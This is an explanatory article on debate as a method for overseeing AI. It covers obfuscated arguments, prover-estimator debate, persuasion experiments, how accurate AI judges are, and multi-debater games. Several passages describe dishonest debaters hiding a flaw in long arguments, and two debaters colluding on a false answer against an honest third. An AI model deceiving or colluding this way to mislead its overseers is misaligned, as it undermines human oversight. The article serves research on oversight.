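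Bob might instead try to persuade the judge that the argument's form is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano think this would work for the prime number. Bob can explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so his failure to find a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. In physics, they found no such way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones. Their honest arguments were also long and depended on many claims. Two had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument tree written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a final claim to favor the honest side.

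Expert intuition may not help Bob either. Like a doctor's diagnosis, it can be hard to break into steps. Bob may feel sure that Alice's approach is wrong but still be unable to find the mistake in her step-by-step argument, because it can look so different from his own reasoning.

Cross-examination does not help Bob, because it catches people who change their story and Alice has no need to change hers. She can define every term, commit to all 91 claims in advance and let Bob question as many copies of her as he likes, and the copies will agree with one another. Cross-examination was supposed to force a liar either to contradict herself or to commit to a clear argument whose flaw the honest debater could attack. Alice has committed to a clear argument, but Bob still can't find the flaw.

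Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust debate only when an argument is short enough for random checks to find a mistake, or strong enough to survive several mistakes. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. A reader suggested making both debaters write out their whole argument in advance. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol in which one debater writes out all her reasoning, has the same limit.

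### Making Alice find the error

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their protocol, Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Software draws a yes or a no at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
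2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The software uses Bob's probabilities to decide at random which claims count as true, and works out what answer they imply. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
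5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim. The possible rewards grow with every round.
6. In the last round, a person judges one small claim, and this judgment replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose she claims that 8,633 is prime and presents her list of 91 claims. Bob says there is a 0% chance that the number is prime and that exactly one of her claims is false. He considers each equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90 in 91 chance of being true.

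Alice earns nothing in step 1, because a 0% chance never produces a yes. She also earns nothing in step 4, because one claim on the list always comes out false, just as Bob's 0% implies. Finally, she picks a claim for the judge, say that 41 does not divide 8,633, and says that Bob's estimate is too low. If the claim is true, she gains 1/91, and if it is false, she loses 90/91. Since she doesn't know where the mistake is either, she has a 90 in 91 chance of the small gain and a 1 in 91 chance of the large loss, so her expected gain is zero. She does no better by saying that Bob's estimate is too high.

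This works only if Bob knows about as much as Alice. If she secretly knew that 89 was a factor, she could choose that claim, say that his estimate was too high and collect 90/91. In the proof, Bob therefore has somewhat more computing power than Alice. Each extra claim he has to consider at once multiplies the computing power he needs by roughly eight, so in practice Alice would have to divide her list into small groups.

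### The stability assumption

Bob can cast the same doubt on an honest argument. Suppose the number is prime and Alice presents a correct list of 91 claims. Bob can say the number has a 0% chance of being prime, while giving each claim a 90 in 91 chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the main question but only slightly wrong about each claim, so Alice scores just 1/91 for exposing him.

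Honest arguments therefore have to be stable, much as in doubly-efficient debate, so that small doubts about the parts add up to no more than a modest doubt about the whole. An argument has stability ρ if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. For the list of 91 claims, ρ is 91, because a 1 in 91 chance of error in each claim is enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

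Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level of the argument. With five levels and a ρ of 4, producing a useful training signal takes on the order of a thousand debates.

If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol tends to reject it whether or not it is true. The stability assumption therefore limits how many questions the protocol can answer, but it isn't needed to stop dishonest arguments from winning on average. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and three additional authors corrected the error in a 2026 version.

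The researchers expect stability to be common where a conclusion depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in much of science and law. Mathematical proofs usually lack it, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. The researchers suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and using their protocol for other claims. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

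*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the idea to other safety researchers, and Barnes replied in the comments. Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about how serious obfuscated arguments are. The original problem was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both has not done that. This seems to describe correctly what remains unsolved. Still, stopping obfuscated arguments from winning is real progress for a supervisor who would rather get no answer than a false one.

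Training models to play this way is a separate problem. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy, but constructing it the way the proof does requires knowing the right answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model as prover and estimator on questions about stories. The models did not learn to argue truthfully and instead settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. But their model had only about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and before training it sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence of how capable models would do.

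### Obfuscation in debates between people

Obfuscated arguments could also come up when an AI model judges a debate between people, but how much they matter depends on the model's task. In a competition, a speaker who senses a mistake in an argument but can't identify it has failed to rebut the argument, so a judge who gives the point to the other side is applying the rules correctly, even if the argument is wrong.

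If the model has to decide which claim is true, as in Robin Hanson's proposal, the mistake matters. But unlike the judge of an oversight debate, the model may be better informed than the debaters. It can also check every step of a 2,000-word submission, so an error is hard to hide in an argument of that length. Hiding one is easier when the argument depends on calculations or sources that the model can't check. For example, a debater could cite hundreds of studies, one of which is badly flawed. The model would then have to decide how much weight to give an unexplained suspicion, like the judge in the physics debates.

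Debates about most disagreements between people may fail in a different way. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post pointed out that people with opposing worldviews rarely agree on the individual steps of an argument, because each side has other beliefs that justify rejecting the other's premises. The opponent can then easily find a step to dispute, but the judge may have no neutral way to settle it.

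### What people cannot stand in for

Experiments with human debaters can show that a set of rules fails. If contractors can find a way to deceive the judge within a few months, a capable AI system probably can too. Good results are harder to interpret, because the dishonest debaters may not have tried hard enough. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well because these debaters overlooked better strategies or gave up too easily. Training could let an AI system try far more strategies than any person and keep the ones that work.

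Another limitation is that the debaters' only advantage was having read a story that the judge hadn't. They weren't better at reasoning, and the judge could have caught up by reading the story in a few hours. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a judge can't follow the full reasoning even with unlimited time. It also didn't test judges with strong opinions on the question.

People may also be less persuasive than AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated.

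The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 percentage points more than the control chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

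In the next experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching reduced the AI's lead only to 4.1 points. The AI normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it send about 51 words after a similar wait, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

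These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because nobody argued the other side. The results suggest that a judge would face more pressure from AI debaters than from the students in Michael's experiment, at least if the AI could write as much as it liked. They don't show that AI debaters would make a judge less accurate, because the policy questions had no known right answer and nobody paid participants to find one.

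Length limits might remove much of that difference. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per turn (about 125 words), which is closer to the restricted AI's messages than to its usual ones. But Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and speed together, so their results don't show which mattered more. In a written debate that the judge reads afterward, only the length limit would still apply. A length limit would also leave an honest debater less room to explain why a complicated lie is wrong.

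## Whether the debaters know more than the judge

Oversight debate is meant to help a weaker judge learn what stronger debaters know. When people debate before an AI model, the judge may know more than the debaters. A current model has been trained on far more text than any debater could read, and on a familiar policy question it probably knows the main studies and the standard criticisms of them.

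Robin Hanson's proposal on Overcoming Bias relies on this reversal. The debaters' main job is to make the model apply knowledge it already has, because Hanson thinks it won't notice conflicts in that knowledge unless someone points them out.

A model asked whether parking charges hurt local shops might give the common view that they do. Asked separately about the research, it might describe several studies that found no such effect. A debater who points out the conflict between these answers gives the model a reason to change its answer without telling it anything new.

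People also know some things that the model doesn't. A shop owner may know that half the city's parking meters are broken, and a debater may cite a study that came out after the model's training ended. But debate is riskier for a well-informed judge, because a clever debater may talk it out of a correct answer.

Nearly all measurements of how much AI judges gain from debate come from debates between AI systems. They show how the gain changes as the debaters' advantage over the judge shrinks, which is indirect evidence about debates where the judge has the advantage.

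### When the judge cannot see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the largest gains from debate. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, read a science fiction story and argued over a question about it for three rounds. One defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. At each turn, the researchers generated 16 arguments and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The judge could not see the story, but software marked every quotation that matched the text.

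| What the AI judge had | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% |
| Consultancy | 54% |
| Debate | 76% |
| The whole story | 92.5% |

Without help, the judge did no better than chance, so debate had a lot of room to improve on that. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 28 points, while consultancy raised it by only six.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is good evidence that having an opponent can make a debater's persuasiveness help the judge, at least when the debaters can quote a text and developers have trained them to be honest.

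The quotations may explain much of the gain. Khan and his co-authors acknowledge that a debater who didn't have to quote the story could invent a different one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) point out that in this experiment the judge did better with the quotations alone than with the quotations and arguments together, and that extra rounds of debate did not help. The debaters may have helped mainly by searching the story for the judge.

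### When everyone sees the same material

Kenton and his co-authors tested whether the gains would survive without a hidden text. Their debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and they tried four judges of different strengths. On text questions with no hidden article, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
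| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. The researchers think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. That would mean debate helps judges between these two in strength, but the only gain in the table is small enough that it could be due to chance.

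To find out why debates failed, the researchers read 24 transcripts in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge itself had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this point. The other 12 were about questions that people and models tend to answer by repeating common falsehoods. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

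A judge may therefore hear the decisive argument and still get the answer wrong. The researchers suspect this is partly because models are trained far more to answer questions than to judge debates. They suggest training judges specifically for debates, which might improve these results.

When there was a hidden article, every judge, even Gemma, did best if the researchers gave it the article. Oversight debate is for cases where that isn't possible because the judge can't read or understand all the evidence. The organizer of a debate between people can usually give the model judge the sources, so the comparison between judging with and without them matters more there.

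### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues got clearer gains in 2026 with newer models and no hidden text. One copy of a model proposed a solution, a second copy could criticize it or agree with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The problems included 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Working alone, the debaters in the five original pairings could solve 61% to 74% of the problems, and the judges could solve 13% to 65%.

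Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table below gives their macro-F1 scores for the judge's verdicts, multiplied here by 100. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approved every solution by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 37.8. "Solution alone" means the judge saw the proposer's solution without further argument.

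| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
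| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, which the researchers count as successes. Debate failed with the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, on both code and mathematics, and with gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models, on code. The larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

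Consultancy is a poor comparison in the mathematics rows, because the judges did better with the solution alone than after hearing the proposer defend it. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy there comes from avoiding that harm. Compared with the solution alone, debate gave gpt-oss no gain on mathematics, and the smallest judge did five points worse. The two logic pairs and the larger Qwen pair on code still gained more than 15 points.

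A reader objected that macro-F1 might favor debate, because it can reward a judge for splitting its verdicts more evenly, even if the judge is guessing. The researchers replied with ordinary accuracy figures. Debate improved accuracy over consultancy by about 11 points for both logic pairs and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. On mathematics, it improved accuracy by 2.5 points for that Qwen pair and 5 points for gpt-oss. Most of these gains were smaller than the gains in macro-F1.

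Elasky and colleagues propose that a judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit from debate. Below that level, the judge summarizes the critic's argument instead of checking it. On code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited in the original experiments did their own checking in at least 78% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. For the judge to benefit, the critic also has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

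The researchers give no single figure for this threshold. It seems to depend on the subject, since the gpt-oss judge failed on code but passed on mathematics. They recommend testing a judge and critic on sample problems before relying on them. They also warn that their original five pairings were too few to establish a rule.

Even a judge that benefits from a critic may be relying heavily on it. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labeled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference is probably because the problems that mislead a critic are harder, but the researchers suspect that the judge was often "just rubber stamping".

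*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also found that the best format depends on the judge's ability. It compared debate with a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger ones did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that stronger judges can learn from the conflict between two debaters, while weaker ones find it easier to check an agreed answer.

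### When the judge catches up with the debaters

A judge that knows more than the debaters will be well above any such threshold, but it may not need their help. Elasky and colleagues' most relevant result for this case comes from a rerun of their programming debates that kept the same solutions and arguments but replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had debated.

| What the judge saw | Weaker judge | Judge equal to the debaters |
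|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

With a better judge, the advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14 points to about three. The better judge was hardly more accurate than the weaker one after a debate, but it was much more accurate without one, because it could find on its own most of what the critic would have pointed out.

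The remaining three points weakly support Hanson. The critic and the judge were the same model, so the critic had no knowledge that the judge lacked, but it still helped the judge notice errors. However, the critic had spent time examining the solution, and the judge might have gained as much from more time to think. The experiment also didn't include a judge better than the debaters, so it can't show whether the advantage would then disappear or become a disadvantage.

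### When the debaters know the same things

It may also matter whether the debaters know different things. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, compares a debate between two models with a single model that improves its own answers. Both methods use the same written principles to score answers. Young proves that if the two debaters have the same knowledge, debate can't produce a better answer than one of them could find alone.

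The proof treats each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a mathematical space. A good answer goes far in a particular direction, and a model can only use the directions it knows. Suppose the better model can reach a score of K alone, and the other model has useful private knowledge of size η. These two quantities are like the two shorter sides of a right triangle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the models can together reach √(K² + η²). The gain from debate is √(K² + η²) − K.

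If K is 0.8, the gains are as follows:

| Useful knowledge only the other model has (η) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 |

When the models differ only a little, debate is hardly worth using. Doubling a small η roughly quadruples the gain from debate, but the gain is still small. When η is much larger than K, the gain is almost as large as η.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. An answer's score has to be a linear function of its features, which excludes principles such as "helpful unless harmful". The same mathematical space has to describe both models. The debaters must play perfectly, and the judge must score every answer without error.

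Young analyzes how good an answer two debaters can find between them, and assumes that the judge will recognize it. A real judge may not be able to tell whether an answer is right, and a critic's argument can help even if the critic knows nothing that the proposer doesn't. This explains why Elasky and colleagues could get gains of 15 points with two copies of the same model. The theorem is therefore a reason to choose debaters with different knowledge, but it doesn't show that debate between copies is useless for oversight.

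Human debaters often have different knowledge. In a debate on parking charges, a shop owner and a traffic engineer could each contribute something the other has never heard, while two students who have read the same briefing may add little to each other's cases. But to tell a well-informed AI judge something new, the debaters would also have to know things the model doesn't. Young's formula doesn't cover this, because it compares the debaters only with each other.

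Competition can also stop debaters from combining what they know. In one of Young's examples, the best answer requires both models to contribute private knowledge, but each gets a bonus for arguing only for its own position. If the bonus is larger than the benefit of cooperating, both hold back and the judge gets a worse answer. The shop owner and the engineer might design a good parking scheme together, but a debate gives each a reason to leave out whatever helps the other side.

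### Corrections and new errors

A change in a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how often debate misled it. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on its own, then hears a debate on each one. If the debates correct 12 of its errors and cause 7 new ones, the judge ends with 75 correct answers.

| Hypothetical judge | Right after the debate | Wrong after the debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
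| Right before the debate | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong before the debate | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

If the researchers reported only the improvement from 70 to 75 correct answers, readers couldn't tell whether the debate had corrected five errors and caused none, or corrected 25 and caused 20. In the second case, the debaters would have talked the judge out of more than a quarter of its correct answers. Someone who wanted to use debate for medical decisions would need to know which had happened.

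Researchers also need both counts to work out whether the improvement could be luck. The judge changed from wrong to right on 12 questions and from right to wrong on seven. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. A split of five to zero would give the same improvement in accuracy but would occur only about 6% of the time.

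The counts also help predict what might happen with a better judge. The debates corrected 40% of the judge's errors (12 of 30) and overturned 10% of its right answers (seven of 70). Suppose those rates stayed the same for judges of different ability:

| Right answers alone | Errors corrected | New errors | Right answers after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

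The same debates would help a judge that starts at 70% accuracy, make no difference to one that starts at 80%, and harm one that starts at 90%, because a more accurate judge has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that a debate could change to wrong ones. In practice, a better judge might also be harder to mislead, so the rates would probably change, but debates that help a weak judge could still harm a strong one.

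After debates, some real judges have become more accurate and others less. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each got about 85% right before the debates. Afterward, GPT-5.2 got 90% right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 79%, though Claude Sonnet 4's drop was more likely to be due to chance than GPT-5.2's gain.

### A test for AI-judged debates between people

If the hypothetical judge were an AI model and the debaters were people, the improvement from 70 to 75 would not show that their arguments helped. The debaters would also have brought sources, and the model might have learned more from reading those alone. If it got 78 questions right that way, the organizers would do better to collect the sources and skip the debate.

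An AI-judged human debate should therefore beat the same model when someone asks it the question directly and gives it the same sources. Researchers could test this by having the model answer under three conditions:

1. It sees only the question.
2. It sees the question and every source that the debaters cited.
3. It sees the question, the sources and the debate.

The debate passes the test if the judge model is more accurate with it than with the sources alone. Comparing the model's accuracy with the sources alone to its accuracy with only the question shows how much the sources helped. Researchers should report both corrections and new errors for each comparison.

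The model should also have the same opportunity to think in every condition. In Hanson's procedure it revises its position three times, so it should get three revisions when it has only the sources. The researchers could also tell it to look for conflicts between its first answer and the details it knows. If it found these conflicts as reliably as the debaters did, Hanson's main reason for involving people would no longer apply.

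A debate could fail this test and still be useful, because the debaters may have found sources that the model would have missed. The researchers could measure that contribution by adding a condition in which the model searches for its own sources. This would separate the value of the debaters' research from the value of their arguments.

The test requires questions with known answers that the model can't remember. People could, for example, debate the likely result of a policy trial before the result is published. The test can't settle whether prisoners should be allowed to vote, and it doesn't apply to tournaments, where the judge decides who argued better.

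Nobody appears to have published such a test. Kenton and colleagues made a similar comparison with AI debaters, and their judges did better when given the hidden article than when given a debate. This was a difficult case for debate because the article was short enough to read and contained the evidence needed to answer the question.

The researchers who ran the GPT-4 Turbo experiment also had GPT-4 judge the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 was more accurate with debates than with consultancies. But the researchers mentioned this result only informally, and consultancy is easier for debate to beat than giving the model the whole story.

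Other studies measure how arguments influence models without testing whether the models become more accurate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had AI advocates argue 15 legal disputes before AI judges. Some advocates received a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real cases, which helps separate the effect of good arguments from that of good presentation. The real judges had disagreed about these cases, so there was no undisputed answer to check the AI judges' verdicts against.

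*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models on real arguments written by people. The models' judgments agreed only slightly with people's about which arguments should change someone's mind, and some models were much harder to persuade than others. This doesn't show which models were better judges, since a model may reject an argument because it resists good and bad arguments alike or because it has information that shows the argument is wrong.

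## Debates with more than two debaters

Adding a third debater could help if debate works best when the debaters know different things. In the debate on parking charges, a bus driver might know something that neither the shop owner nor the traffic engineer does. But with three debaters, two could also gain an advantage by working together against the third.

### A new pair at each step

Irving and colleagues considered using a separate pair of agents for each step of a debate. Alice₁ and Bob₁ make the opening statements, Alice₂ and Bob₂ make the next ones, and so on. The judge reads the whole debate and picks a winner in each pair, so each pair plays its own zero-sum game.

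The advantage is that no agent has to defend another's mistake. Suppose Alice₂ wrongly says that a passport takes six months to arrive. In an ordinary debate, Alice would have a reason to stand by this claim until the end. Here, Alice₇ can correct it, because her score depends only on how her own statement compares with Bob₇'s.

The drawback is that the judge has to score individual statements. A judge who can tell which side won a debate may not know whether a particular statement helped, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go but may not be able to tell which moves were mistakes, even after watching the whole game.

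Equilibria are also harder to compute with more than two debaters. A computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time if the game is written as a table of payoffs. With three or more players, the problem belongs to a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution but probably no fast general method for finding it. This is true even when the payoffs sum to zero, because adding a bystander who receives whatever the others lose turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. A player's payoff is also the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but with three players, one equilibrium may be much worse for an honest debater than another.

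Irving and his co-authors still thought that the many-agent version might be stronger if researchers could solve these problems. It can reproduce any two-player debate by giving every Alice the same score, and they knew of no natural way for a two-player debate to reproduce the many-agent version.

### Two against one

Suppose three debaters argue about when an unsigned painting was made. Alice says it dates from after 1700, because it contains Prussian blue, a pigment nobody could make before then. Bob and Carol both say it dates from 1650, which is false. The debaters whose date the judge accepts share six points equally. We then subtract two points from all three debaters, so that the payoffs add to zero.

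| Who defends the true date | If the judge accepts the true date | If the judge accepts the false date |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice +4, Bob −2, Carol −2 | Alice −2, Bob +1, Carol +1 |
| Alice and Carol | Alice +1, Bob −2, Carol +1 | Alice −2, Bob +4, Carol −2 |
| All three | 0 each | Not possible |

A judge that sides with the majority will accept 1650, because two debaters support it. Alice loses two points for telling the truth and would have lost nothing by saying 1650 too. Carol has no reason to switch to the true date, since she gets one point either way. If all three say 1650, none of them can gain by telling the truth alone, so the shared lie is an equilibrium.

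Suppose the judge ignores how many debaters support each date and, whenever they disagree, picks the true date with probability p. If Alice alone tells the truth, her expected score is 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2 points, which is better than joining the lie if p is above one-third. But if the other two tell the truth, a lone liar's expected score is 4 − 6p points, so lying is worthwhile unless the judge is right at least two-thirds of the time. With two debaters sharing a prize in the same way, lying would stop being worthwhile once the judge was right half the time. Splitting the prize among three makes disagreeing with the other debaters more attractive, whether or not the lone debater is right.

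The payoffs also reward an alliance. When the judge accepts the false date, Bob and Carol together gain the two points that Alice loses. Carol may be the only one who knows that Bob's main document is a forgery, but she could lose her share of those points if she exposes it. In a two-player debate against Bob, she would gain by exposing it.

### Four teams in one debate

British Parliamentary debate limits alliances by ranking its four teams separately. Two teams, opening and closing government, support the motion, and two, opening and closing opposition, oppose it. First place usually earns three points, second two, third one and last none, so the total is six. A team therefore earns nothing directly when the other team on its side does well.

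According to the WUDC manual, a closing team's arguments must be consistent with those of its opening team but distinct from them. If Bob were the opening government team and Carol the closing one, Carol couldn't share first place by repeating Bob's case. She would have to add arguments of her own, which the judges would compare with Bob's.

However, under the consistency rule, a closing government team that notices a false claim by its opening team isn't supposed to build its case on contradicting it. It also can't question the claim through a point of information (an interjection of up to 15 seconds), because only the other side may offer those. Separate agents at each step would avoid this problem, since a later agent would be free to correct an earlier one on the same side.

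Teams can also try to keep a rival out of the debate. The opening teams finish their speeches halfway through and can then take part only through points of information. The manual describes a closing opposition speaker who keeps refusing points from the opening government team but accepts one from the closing government team. Judges may take this as a sign that the speaker is avoiding the opening team's arguments.

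### Ranking four teams

A model that ranks four teams has to choose among 24 possible orders, instead of the two possible in a two-team debate. It also has to compare teams that hardly argued with each other. The two government teams never answer each other, so the model has to work out what the closing team added to the opening team's case. To compare the opening government team with the closing opposition team, it has to judge how well the opening team's case held up against arguments that its speakers had little chance to answer.

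When a debate has more than two teams, judges have to do more than decide which side won. In a championship debate about putting an international body in charge of all water resources, the human judges picked the two government teams as the best. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favored the closing teams throughout its analysis and named the closing opposition team the winner. Their own system, Debatrix, picked the same two teams as the judges, but it didn't have to rank all four.

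*DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 32 British Parliamentary debates from major tournaments, with 256 speeches in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku each received the transcripts and the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) manual. For each debate, the models ranked all four teams and all eight speakers, and scored each speech from 50 to 100.

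All three models had an average error of about one when ranking teams, which apparently means they put a typical team one place too high or too low. A random order would be off by 1.25 places on average, so the models did only slightly better than chance.

Their speech scores were even less useful. About 70% were within five points of the official score, but a judge who gave every speech 80 would probably have been that close more than 90% of the time, because official scores averaged 80.25 with a standard deviation of only 2.69.

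These results don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do. Tiwari and colleagues blamed the length of the debates, and newer models handle long texts much better. The test also doesn't measure how often two human panels would agree on the order of the four teams, and that rate of agreement limits how closely even a perfect judge could match the official ranking.

### Three, five and seven AI debaters

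In most experiments with three or more AI debaters, the debate ends in a vote instead of a judge's verdict. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared the two methods on the same debates. Three, five or seven models answered a question in turn, each reading what the others had written.

One voting rule stopped the debate once most of the models agreed, and another stopped it once all of them did. A third stopped it once the answers were concentrated enough, as measured by their entropy. With seven models and four answer options, a four-to-three split was enough to stop the debate under this third rule, but a three-two-two split wasn't. None of these rules takes into account the models' reasons for their answers.

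The judge, GPT-5-mini, worked differently:

1. If all the debaters agreed after one round, the debate ended with their answer and the judge played no part.
2. Otherwise, the judge scored each debater from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, such as evidence, logic and handling of counterarguments, for a maximum of 40 points.
3. Software averaged the scores of the debaters who supported each answer and chose the answer with the highest average.
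4. The debaters argued for another round and the judge scored them again. If the same answer came out on top, it won. If not, the majority decided.

Averaging the scores for each answer keeps an answer from winning just because more debaters support it. If Bob and Carol scored 24 and 26 for the false date and Alice scored 30 for the true one, the averages would be 25 and 30, so Alice's answer would win. Adding the scores instead would give the false date 50 points, and it would win. But averaging could let someone sabotage an answer by defending it badly. If a fourth debater supported Alice's answer with an argument that scored only 16, the average for the true date would fall to 23 and the false date would win.

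The table shows the percentage of right answers on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In each debate, all the debaters were copies of the same model.

| Debaters and method | Three debaters | Five debaters | Seven debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, majority | 60.4 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, judge | 67.2 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, majority | 72.2 | 72.8 | 70.8 |
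| Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 72.6 | 73.2 | 71.4 |

The judge helped the weaker model by seven to nine points and the stronger one by less than a point. Going from three debaters to seven made little difference with either method.

An experiment in which GPT-5-mini judged debates among three copies of Phi-4-mini is weak evidence about oversight because the judge was more capable than the debaters. On questions about legal contracts, GPT-5-mini was right 83.4% of the time when it answered alone, but the debates it judged on the same questions produced the right answer only 64.8% of the time. The debaters also got no reward for winning, so the experiment can't show whether two of them would form an alliance against a third.

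### Competition, consensus and collaboration

Carro and colleagues cite *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) as an example of debate with multiple agents, but each of its debates has only two debaters and a judge. The debates differ in whether the debaters compete, try to agree or collaborate.

In the competitive version, each debater tries to convince the judge of its assigned answer. In the consensus version, the two models revise their answers until they agree. In the collaborative version, they still defend different answers but are instructed to fill gaps in each other's reasoning, accept valid points and admit a possible weakness in their own case.

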